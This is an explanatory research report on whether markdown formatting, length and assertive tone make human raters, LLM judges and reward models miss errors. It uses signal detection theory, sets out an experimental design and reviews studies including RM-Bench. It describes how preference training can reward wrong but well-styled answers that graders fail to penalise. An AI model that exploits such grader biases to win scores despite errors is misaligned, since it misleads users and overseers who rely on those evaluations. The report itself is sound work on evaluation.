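# Whether heavily formatted language model answers hide errors from human and model raters

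## What it means for formatting to hide an error, and how to test it

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often answer with headings, bullet points, bold text and tables. They produce these with markdown, plain-text marks that a chat window turns into layout. For example, two asterisks on either side of a word make it bold, and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet point. Many of the people and programs that score such answers prefer the formatted ones. That preference doesn't show whether formatting also makes them miss mistakes, which is harder to test.

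Take a piece of school arithmetic. A train covers 150 km in 2 hours 30 minutes; what is its average speed? Here is a wrong answer in prose:

> Two hours thirty minutes is 2.3 hours, and 150 km divided by 2.3 hours is about 65 km/h, so the train's average speed is about 65 km/h.

And here it is in markdown, as a chat window would display it:

> **Average speed of the train**
>
> - **Distance:** 150 km
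> - **Time:** 2 hours 30 minutes = 2.3 hours
> - **Calculation:** 150 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 65
>
> **Answer: about 65 km/h**

Thirty minutes is half an hour, so the correct time is 2.5 hours and the correct speed is 60 km/h. Someone grading the markdown version might notice the 2.3 and deduct as much as they would without the formatting. They might notice it but deduct less because the answer is tidy. Or they might miss it because the false conversion is now in a list of givens and looks copied from the question. The formatting could also make the mistake easier to catch, since it is now on its own line instead of in the middle of a sentence.

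### Who does the rating

In this report, a "rater" is any person or model that scores or compares answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known public example of human raters, a website where a user asks a question, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the same job. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual forms of its verdict: a score (such as 1 to 10), a yes or no, or a choice between two answers, sometimes with ties allowed. LLM judges cost far less than people, but their mistakes carry over into the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. That judge would report an accuracy of 60% for a model that is right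 half the time.

Developers train a reward model, usually itself a language model, on preference data to give each answer a single score. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) lists its main uses as training other models, picking the best of several sampled answers, and evaluation. Preference training pushes a model towards answers that raters prefer, either through a reward model or directly from compared pairs of answers. This training does not penalize an error that raters fail to notice.

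### Liking, bonus and hiding

A rater may prefer formatted answers, choosing the markdown version even when the content is the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a near-unanimous preference of this kind in four of five LLM judges. Because the two versions have equivalent content, this preference is not evidence about whether formatting hides errors.

A rater's liking for formatting becomes a bonus when it affects the scores of answers that differ in correctness. The rater notices the incorrect 2.3, takes off two points, and gives one back for the layout. If the bonus is large enough, a wrong answer in markdown scores higher than a right one in prose, even though the rater saw the mistake. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found a related trade-off in ratings of deliberately flawed answers. Those with factual errors scored higher than those that were too short or contained grammatical errors.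 The ratings alone don't show whether the raters missed the false facts or noticed them and minded them less than bad grammar.

Formatting hides errors when it makes a rater worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People often assert that this happens without separating it from the bonus, a rise in ratings for right and wrong answers alike. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), for example, concludes that fluent language and citation practices "can mask factual inaccuracies" from human evaluators. Better controlled evidence that layout can hide errors comes from a related task, in which models answer questions about tables that contain errors. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) varied the layout of the tables while keeping the question, the contents and the correct answer the same. Wide tables lowered the share of relevant errors that the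 models discovered by 16.2 percentage points for Qwen, 9.6 for MiniMax and 7.9 for GPT. GPT also discovered only 43.9% of the errors when the critical rows were near the top of the table, compared with 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Wide tables differ greatly from bulleted answers, and the models were answering questions rather than rating answers, but these results make it a serious possibility that layout hides errors from raters.

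*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates judgement errors from judgement biases. A judge makes an error when it accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" because it failed to notice the mistake. It has a bias when something irrelevant, such as formatting, changes its verdict while the quality of the answers stays the same. The field's usual terms do not quite cover hiding, which is both an error and a bias because formatting causes the judge to miss a mistake.

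The remedy depends on whether formatting raises the scores raters give or keeps them from seeing errors. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a similar problem in factories, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors have become less willing to call an item faulty, and remedies for that would fail if they had instead become less able to see the faults. Similarly, an evaluator can estimate a formatting bonus and subtract it from a score, but this will not reveal an error that the rater never saw.

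### Measuring it with single answers

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, exists to pull these two things apart. Suppose a rater sees one answer at a time and says whether it contains an error. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers the rater flags. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct answers the rater flags. The theory supposes that each answer arouses some amount of suspicion, more for wrong answers on average but with a good deal of overlap, and that the rater flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

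d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share to a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater is guessing. The rater's threshold is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, which is above zero if the rater is reluctant to flag anything.

Now some invented numbers. The rater sees 100 wrong and 100 correct answers in prose, and as many in markdown.

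| | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Markdown, if there is only a bonus | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Markdown, if there is hiding | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

In both markdown rows the rater catches 69 errors instead of 84, so counting only caught errors would not distinguish a bonus from hiding. A bonus makes the rater more lenient towards all answers, including correct ones, but the rater can still tell wrong answers from correct ones as well as before, whereas hiding makes them harder to tell apart. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it drops from 84% to 81% in the bonus row even though discrimination has not changed. Stanislaw and Todorov make the general point that hit rates and percentages correct both mix leniency with discrimination.

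*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which concerns when models should apply a user's stated preferences, uses a quick version of the test. If hits and false alarms move in the same direction, the threshold has probably shifted. If false alarms rise while hits fall, discrimination has probably declined. In an intermediate case, if hits had dropped to 69 and false alarms had stayed at 16, d′ would have fallen to about 1.5, which still counts as hiding.

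d′ is free of the bonus only if suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for wrong and correct answers. A yes-or-no task cannot check this, but a graded scale can, since every cut-off on the scale supplies another pair of H and F. Rates of exactly 0 or 1, which strong LLM judges produce fairly often, make z infinite. A common repair adds half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to each number of trials. Formatting could well shift both the threshold and the discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on telling true from false over 168,000 trials and found that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, shifted the two together.

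### Measuring it with pairs

Much preference data comes as choices between two answers. Here the rater compares two impressions and picks the stronger, and the chance of picking the correct answer is

P(correct answer chosen) = Φ(d + b·f)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. d is discrimination and b is the bonus. f is +1 if the correct answer has the richer formatting, −1 if the incorrect one has it, and 0 if the two formats match, in which case the bonus drops out. Discrimination in pairs is related to d′ for single answers by d = d′/√2, because a comparison includes the noise of two impressions, so a d′ of 2.0 should give 92% correct choices in matched pairs. Psychologists often use such forced choices because they involve no threshold, but the result measures discrimination cleanly only if the rater has no prior leaning towards either option,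 and a taste for markdown is such a leaning. Sridharan et al. (2014) point out that the theory can quantify this kind of leaning where experimenters cannot train it away, which is what b does here.

Suppose two raters judge a style-conflict pair, in which the correct answer is plain and the incorrect one is more richly formatted. The first rater discriminates better but favors markdown (d = 1.5, b = 0.5), while the second has no formatting preference (d = 1.0, b = 0). Both choose the correct answer 84% of the time, because the first rater's d minus b is 1.0, the same as the second's. On matched-format pairs, the first rater chooses correctly 93% of the time and the second 84%.

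If markdown makes errors less visible, it improves the impression of wrong answers only, by some amount h. Two plain answers then give Φ(d), two markdown answers Φ(d − h), and a style-conflict pair Φ(d − h − b). Because h and b always appear together in style-conflict pairs, no number of those pairs can separate them. Separating them requires pairs in which both answers are plain and pairs in which both use markdown. RM-Bench, a test for reward models that crosses right and wrong answers with three styles, has both kinds. Zhou and colleagues use only style-conflict pairs to measure what they call beauty bias. They strip the formatting from the better answer, add formatting to the worse one, and count how many of the judge's correct verdicts flip, but a flip may come from the formatting bonus (b) or from hiding (h).

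Votes collected in the wild have a different limitation, because they don't record which answers contained errors. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, models each vote with a logistic relative of the formula above. It adds the difference in strength between the two models to separate terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, bold elements and lists. Length was the dominant style factor, followed by markdown. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also treats length and markdown as confounders in its ranking from human votes. These terms estimate only the bonus an answer gets for its style. Testing for hiding would require labelling the answers for errors and checking whether formatting helped the wrong ones more than the right ones. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational and say they want to run randomised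 trials.

### The ideal experiment

To test whether formatting hides errors, a researcher can start with a short, correct answer in plain text and make a false copy by changing one detail, such as 2.5 hours to 2.3. The researcher then adds markdown to both without changing any words. Each question then has four answers: correct and plain, correct and formatted, false and plain, and false and formatted.

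Each rater would see only one version of each question, chosen at random, because anyone who saw two would notice what had changed. The rater would say whether the answer contains an error and where, so that lucky guesses can be identified, and then score its quality. We would use the error judgments to calculate d′, a measure of how well raters distinguish answers with errors from answers without them, separately for plain text and markdown. A lower d′ for markdown would indicate that the formatting hides errors. Comparing the quality scores of correct answers in the two formats would show how much raters reward formatting itself. Other raters would compare pairs of answers, one correct and one with an error. In some pairs both answers would have the same format, and in others only the answer with the error would be in markdown.

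A test should also vary the instructions given to raters. People who vote on chatbot answers pick the one they prefer and aren't told to look for mistakes. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts and had two models review them. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review and 22.2% when the prompt stressed verification. Formatting might affect error detection under only one of these instructions.

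The planted error should come from a mechanical edit, because that is easy to verify. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) instead had a language model write the wrong answers, and a misplaced setting cut many of them off after a few words. One judge then appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap remained when Ballı increased the number of items from 50 to 500 and when a controlled test swapped the model that wrote the answers, but it disappeared once Ballı corrected the setting. Ballı found the fault by reading twenty of the generated texts, and now advises reading fifteen to twenty items per condition before computing anything. When a script swaps a number, a simple comparison of the two strings shows whether the swap took place. In a trial with 50 sentences, 20 of them left unchanged on purpose, the comparison sorted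 every one correctly. Formatting can be checked in a similar way, since deleting the markdown marks should restore the plain version exactly.

Real formatted answers differ from prose in wording as well as marks. In the train example, the markdown version lost its "so" and gained the labels "Distance" and "Time". An experiment that changes only the marks will miss any effect these wording changes have on a reader. It is still the experiment to run first, because its result has fewer possible explanations.

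### What can spoil the result

Length is the most obvious confound, because formatted answers tend to be longer and raters reward length. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by dropping pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one, which is a fairly loose limit. Length also affects the preference for markdown itself. Ballı showed judges the same correct Turkish answer with and without a bullet point in front. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time for answers of one or two words and 81% of the time for answers of sixteen words or more. GLM's rate fell from 89% to 65%, and Gemini almost never chose the bulleted version.

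Most experimenters add formatting by asking a language model to rewrite the answer, and the model changes other things as well. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was asked to change. They therefore rewrite twice, turning the prose answer into markdown and then back into prose, and compare the two rewrites, which should both contain the same unwanted corrections. This works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to that of the formatting. The first condition looks doubtful for formatting, since turning prose into bullets drops connecting words, which the model has to invent when it turns the bullets back into prose.

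A rewriting model may also repair the planted error without anyone noticing. To catch this, Zhou and colleagues have a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the altered pairs again, and keep only those where its choice matches the original human preference. This removes damaged pairs, but it must also remove pairs in which the formatting misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are the ones the test is meant to study. The remaining pairs therefore probably understate how often formatting misleads judges of similar ability.

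A human study and a model study can use the same file and still present different things to their raters. A person in a chat window sees bold type and bullets, but a person shown unrendered markdown sees clutter. An LLM judge or a reward model receives the asterisks and hyphens, and *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) accordingly prints its example of formatting bias as raw source.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that LLM judges scored identical texts differently depending on the filename. The lasting part of the bias was small and favoured human authors over language models, but a part that varied with context was often stronger. Researchers can easily remove names, but Markdown may also act as a label if raters associate bullets and bold type with chatbots. Researchers can't remove that cue without also removing the formatting they want to test.

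Finally, the errors must be moderately difficult to catch. If raters catch every error in both formats, or none in either, the test can't show whether formatting makes a difference. One of Ballı's judges had this problem after the pipeline repair, when it picked the correct answer every time. So did both models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, which detected no reversed trends. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, uses a model to remove errors that would be too easy to spot. A test of hiding needs to remove errors that are too hard as well, and it should identify both kinds by having a separate group of raters review plain versions.

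### How many judgements it takes

Suppose raters catch 60% of planted errors in plain text and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 50% in markdown. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two averages, along with the usual conventions: a 5% risk of finding an effect that does not exist, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding one that does. Those conventions supply the values 1.96 and 0.842. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is p(1 − p), so

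n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 385

judgements of wrong answers in each format. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a slightly different version for proportions, which comes to 388, and note that halving the effect quadruples the sample. A fall of five points would take roughly 1,500 per format.

These judgements must be independent. Ten people who judge forty answers each do not supply 400 independent judgements, because a careless person is likely to be careless on all forty, and asking one LLM judge about the same answer again mostly returns the same verdict. The figure of 385 also covers only the hit rate, which cannot separate hiding from a bonus. To test for a fall in d′, the experimenter must also measure the false alarm rate, which has its own sampling error. If that rate stays at 10%, the same calculation on the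 z scale gives about 1,100 judgements for each of the four versions.

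## Early tests of people and LLM judges on decorated and flawed answers

Researchers began testing raters on altered answers in 2023, when GPT-4 was the usual LLM judge. None of the early studies presented both correct and false answers in both plain text and markdown, so none directly tests whether formatting hides errors, but they do test parts of that question. One added markdown and emoji to answers, another planted false facts in long and short answers, and a third made answers sound more assertive and asked people to report errors.

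### Markdown and emoji that change a verdict

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen and colleagues (2024) had people and language models compare pairs of answers, some of which they had altered. Changes included a factual error, fake references and "rich content", meaning markdown and emoji. Both people and models were vulnerable to these changes, though to different degrees.

Their measure, the attack success rate, is the share of verdicts that switch to the losing answer after the experimenters alter it. If a judge prefers the first answer in 100 pairs, but switches to the second in 30 of them once it has headings and emoji, the rate is 30%.

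Adding rich content to an answer introduces no error, so when a rater switches to the decorated answer, the switch mainly shows a bonus for formatting. But the answer may have originally lost because of a flaw that the decoration then made harder to see. Only a record of which answers contained errors could rule that out. Planting an error in the decorated answer would not settle the question, because the result is a style-conflict pair, which cannot separate a preference for formatting from a failure to notice the error.

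The rate also needs a baseline, especially for people. If one answer is better by 0.5 on the scale used for pairs above, 69% of people will choose it. In a new group shown the same pair, 31% will choose the weaker answer. A formatting bonus of 0.5 for the weaker answer raises that figure to 50%, so markdown accounts for only 19 of the 50 points. A model that returns the same verdict on every run has a baseline of zero. Comparing the raw rates of people and models could therefore make people look more susceptible to formatting than they are.

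### False facts in longer and shorter answers

*Style Over Substance*, which Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji first posted in July 2023, uses answers with planted errors but no markdown. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, in twelve versions each, made up of six kinds of answer at about 100 words and about 50. One kind was correct, and three others had one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. The last two had correct facts but the spelling mistakes of an advanced English learner or the grammar mistakes of an intermediate one. Wu and Aji checked all the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the requested mistakes.

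The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were often absurd, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The researchers paired every version with every other, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They hired 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the pairs, and had GPT-4 and Claude-1 judge the same ones. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200. The researchers then converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A version rated 100 points above another has an expected score of 64% against it, counting a tie as half a win.

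The crowd workers' scores fit the paper's best-known result, that factual errors lower an answer's score less than brevity or bad grammar. They gave long answers with major errors 1025 points, ungrammatical ones 1015 and short correct ones 970. GPT-4 likewise rated long answers with several minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096). But the experts gave long answers with major errors 892 points, far below short correct ones (1029) and ungrammatical ones (1108). They were lenient only towards a single minor error, giving answers of that kind 1137 points.

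The design crosses length with factual errors, so its ratings also allow a rough test of whether length, rather than markdown, hides errors. If length made major errors harder to see, they would lower the rating of a long answer less than that of a short one. The gaps below are calculated from the published ratings.

| Judge | Lead of correct over major errors, 100 words | The same lead, 50 words | Lead of long correct over short correct |
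|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 66 | 33 | 121 |
| Experts | 270 | 197 | 133 |
| GPT-4 | 621 | 386 | 386 |
| Claude-1 | 341 | 270 | 268 |

For all four kinds of judge, major errors lowered the ratings of long answers more than those of short ones, the opposite of what we would expect if length hid errors. The results for a single minor error are mixed. It lowered GPT-4's ratings by 67 points for long answers and 108 for short ones. The experts' ratings fell by 25 and 65 points respectively, and Claude-1's fell by 55 at both lengths. Even a judge who notices a mistake might deduct less for it in a long answer, because it is a smaller part of the whole. The experts' figures are also unreliable, since some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, so the long and short answers do not contain the same mistakes.

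The last column shows how much the judges favored longer answers. Crowd workers favored an extra fifty words almost twice as strongly as the absence of major errors. The extra words also add advice, so this preference is not purely about presentation.

An LLM judge can notice an error and still reward the answer. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's written explanations and found cases in which it had detected the factual errors in a long answer but still preferred that answer to a short, correct one. In those cases, GPT-4 gave more weight to length and detail than to the errors it had listed.

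The crowd workers' ratings are harder to interpret. Their 66-point gap means that a correct answer had an expected score of only 59% against one of the same length with several major errors. Careless reading seems a likelier explanation than ignorance, since an adult doesn't need specialist knowledge to doubt that ten cups of coffee a day will cure stress. Workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting, a rule meant to prevent careless reading. Raters who are this poor at telling correct answers from flawed ones are of little use for testing whether formatting hides errors.

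Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This corrected GPT-4's order on accuracy, with short correct answers (1158) well above long ones with several minor errors (993), and ungrammatical answers (1018) above those with major errors (794). The crowd workers still rated long answers with several minor errors (1036) above short correct ones (963), and they rated short answers with major errors (955) about the same as short correct ones.

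The comparison was not quite fair to the workers, who answered all three questions on one screen, whereas GPT-4 received each in a separate query. When GPT-4 received all three at once, its accuracy verdicts got worse, and it rated long answers with one minor error (1221) above short correct ones (1146). It still rated the short correct answers above those with several minor errors, so asking the questions together can explain only part of the difference between the workers and GPT-4.

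GPT-4's improvement suggests that it could already detect many of the errors but weighed them against length and grammar in its overall verdict. A question about accuracy may instead make a judge check more carefully. The models that reviewed scientific manuscripts also found more planted errors when the prompt stressed verification. In either case, asking about accuracy is an easy remedy for a model, but Wu and Aji found no such remedy for crowd workers.

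### Assertive answers and the errors people report

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked people to mark the errors in answers, because a preference can't show what a rater noticed. The 1,500 answers came from five language models, which summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to respond cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively, or in simple or complex language. The others had no such instruction.

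One group of crowd workers marked whether each answer contained any of seven types of error, including false facts, repetition and contradictions. A second group rated its overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. Since the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the authors also checked 300 answers themselves. They present their marks as a useful estimate of the true error rates, but don't claim that the marks are unbiased.

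The shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer, were as follows.

| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowd workers | Errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the workers reported fewer errors and the authors found more. Even if all their reports were correct, the workers caught at most 57% of the false answers in the cautious group and 9% in the assertive group. Complexity had no comparable effect on the workers, who reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

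Workers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spends less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error, which leaves little time to look things up. This cannot explain all the missed errors, because workers also missed repetition, which is visible on the page. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of assertive answers, while the workers found it in 1.2%. For answers generated without an instruction, the figures were much closer, at 5.1% and 3.2%. The authors' percentages are based on only a handful of repetitive answers, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

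These results are the best early evidence that the manner of an answer affects the errors people report. However, the same table could result if assertive answers made people more reluctant to report errors, without making them worse at telling true from false. For example, suppose workers have a d′ (a measure of how well they tell true from false) of 1.0 whatever the tone. If they flag 25% of the false cautious answers and 4.6% of the correct ones, their overall rate is 7.1%. If an assertive tone makes them more reluctant, so that they flag 7% of the false answers and 0.7% of the correct ones, the overall rate is 2.2%. Both rates match the published figures, even though the workers discriminate equally well in each case. Comparing the workers' marks with the authors' marks answer by answer would help decide between the two explanations, and Hosking and colleagues have released their data.

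The answers also differed in more than tone, because the models wrote a new answer under each instruction. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. It is also uncertain whether the assertive answers were more prone to error. The reported percentages fit 6 false answers out of 48 in the cautious group and 14 out of 57 in the assertive group, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

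Layout may have changed along with tone. The paper prints two models' answers to a question about making sloe gin, a liqueur. Cohere's Command model wrote the cautious version as a paragraph and the assertive one as a list of ingredients followed by numbered steps. Meta's Llama 2 also switched from a paragraph to a numbered list when told to be assertive. Two examples can't show how common this was, but how-to questions like this one were one of the three sources of prompts. Some of the apparent effect of tone could come from formatting.

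Another part of the study suggests why people might report fewer errors in well-presented answers. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the question. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it guide their marks for specific errors. If a bad impression leads people to report errors that aren't there, a good one could plausibly lead them to overlook real errors. Workers did tend to give more assertive answers higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68).

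### The same reasoning in a more confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) fixed the main weakness of Hosking and colleagues' earlier design by changing the tone without rewriting the answer. They started with a model's step-by-step explanations of its moral judgements about 400 scenes, each with a picture and a text. They left some explanations intact and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in the rest. Then they swapped words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Each of 800 people saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

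People flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations, 39.4% of those with an omission, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 69.0% of those with a contradiction. These rates give a d′ of about 0.7 for omissions and about 1.5 for invented details and contradictions. People could find many of the errors, so presentation could affect how many they find.

The confident tone made people report fewer errors when the reasoning was otherwise the same, multiplying the odds of flagging an error by about 0.6. If someone had a 66% chance of flagging a flawed explanation in neutral wording, confident wording would lower it to about 54%. Park and colleagues interpret this as a loss of scrutiny, but their estimate covers intact and flawed explanations together. The same change in odds would lower false alarms from 15% to about 10%, so people would still distinguish flawed explanations from intact ones about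 as well as before. Testing whether a confident tone hides errors would require estimating its effect separately for intact and flawed explanations.

Tone did not change people's agreement with the model's verdict or their trust in the model. Confident wording led people to report fewer errors without making them like the answer more, so preferences may not work as a warning sign.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated the effect of confidence on acceptance by leaving out the answer. Their participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On average, they relied on strongly worded openings 65% of the time, with rates from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Because participants never saw an answer, these figures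 measure their willingness to accept one, not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Readers may therefore already take plain prose as confident, so it is not a neutral baseline.

Some evidence suggests that wording can also change how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read the record of a puzzle task in which a helper gives instructions and a worker places the pieces. They then used the worker's message to judge its latest move. People who read a generic message accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves. A message describing the move lowered this to 57.1%, and a hedged message to 36.4%, close to the 30.1% for people who could see the board. Hedging also widened the gap between people's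 responses to correct and wrong moves, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every move.

However, the hedged and descriptive messages gave readers more information, which bold type or bullet points may not do. The benefit also depended on when the worker hedged. When it hedged only if a measure of its uncertainty passed a threshold, people accepted 50.2% of the wrong moves, and their ability to tell right moves from wrong ones did not improve in the same way. The main conditions had about 42 people each, a small sample for comparing such differences.

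### Which findings about people still hold

GPT-4, Claude-1 and the other models in these early studies have long since been replaced, and their scores are weak evidence about the judges of 2026, which need their own tests. The findings about people should remain relevant for longer. The best-supported finding is that crowd workers miss many factual errors even when presentation gives the false answer no advantage.

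A more recent figure comes from *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had one model write two long factual answers to each question, then planted errors in one of them by hand. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest. Both answers came from the same model and presumably looked much alike, so this is close to a test with matched formatting. Leaving out the ties, d is about 0.7.

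The same study shows that an LLM judge can score low for reasons unrelated to formatting. GPT-4o chose correctly on 63% of these pairs when the prompt just asked for the better text, and on 78% with longer instructions that included writing its own answer first. Adding web searches to check the facts raised its accuracy to 81% with the simple prompt and 80% with the longer one. With the simple prompt alone, the judge had missed many errors that the same model could find.

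*Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (2025) found that factuality predicted overall quality better than informativeness or formality did in a set of 1,200 long answers. In Hosking and colleagues' data, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. The two studies used different methods, and Hosking and colleagues took the error marks and the quality scores from different people, which weakens the link between the marks and the scores. Both results are compatible with raters who care about facts and penalise the errors they notice, but miss many others. A rater who overlooks a false claim will give the answer high marks for both factuality and quality.

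Crowd workers also often disagree with experts. Wu and Aji found almost no agreement between the two groups beyond chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a much larger set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. It found large disagreement between the groups on individual items, which a ranking of a few models can conceal. A crowd can therefore rank models reasonably well while missing errors in particular answers that experts would catch. Preference training uses the individual verdicts, so agreement on the final rankings is weak evidence that crowd judgments are reliable enough for training.

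## RM-Bench: reward models choosing between right and wrong answers in three styles

A reward model keeps no memory of the answers it has scored, so researchers can give it every version of the same answer, which they can't do with a person. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with right and wrong answers, each written in three styles. The test comes closer to the ideal experiment than any of the early studies of people and LLM judges, and researchers still use it to compare reward models.

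### Nine pairings for each question

Earlier tests of reward models often compared an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues wanted pairs that differ by a subtle mistake. GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong answers, except for some in the safety category. For general chat questions, the researchers had it insert errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, which they identified using known answers and automatic tests. In the safety category, a wrong answer helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

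GPT-4o tends to answer in detailed markdown. The researchers asked it to remove the markdown without changing the content, then to summarise the detailed plain-text answer into a concise one. Each question therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which make nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the right answer higher.

The error can be as small as one word. One question asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat, which in a famous thought experiment is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A false version is identical except that it says "entanglement", which is a different phenomenon. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the false one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer false answer with an extra clause about the paradoxical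 nature of quantum mechanics, ranking it above the correct answer.

That looks like a bonus for length, because the clause is plain text. To check whether the clause also hid the error, we would need the score of the correct answer with the same clause. Even then we would find little hiding, because the reward model barely distinguished "superposition" from "entanglement" in the short answers.

### Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy

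Liu and colleagues sort the nine pairs into three groups by which answer has the richer style. They rank Markdown as the richest style, followed by detailed plain text and then concise answers.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer plain | Wrong answer in markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer in markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

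Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each averaged over three pairs of answers. The right answer has the richer style in the Easy pairs, both answers have the same style in the Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard pairs. Guessing gives 50% on each measure.

Of the nearly 40 reward models that the researchers tested in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. The paper emphasized the Hard score because it was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

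The 46.6% is an average over four categories. The model's Hard accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, but about 93% in safety, where right and wrong answers differ in obvious ways. Averaged over the three categories other than safety, it chose the wrong answer in the richer style more than two-thirds of the time. If the style only hid errors, it would at worst make right and wrong answers indistinguishable, which would leave accuracy at 50%. For accuracy to fall to about 30%, the reward model must be giving higher scores for the style itself.

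A high Hard score is also less impressive than it sounds. The two highest in 2024 were 69.6%, from a version of Tulu 2.5, and 69.4%, from SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. Both models scored lower on Easy pairs (53.6% and 57.5%), so they favored the plainer answer. On Normal pairs they scored 63.0% and 67.6%, well below the Skywork model.

### Separating the bonus from discrimination

The formula for pairs, P = Φ(d + b·f), allows a rough separation. Here f is +1 for Easy pairs, 0 for Normal pairs and −1 for Hard pairs, so that

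d = z(Normal)

b = [z(Easy) − z(Hard)] / 2

As before, d is discrimination and b is the bonus. The richer styles in RM-Bench are also longer, so b is now a bonus for style as a whole, including length.

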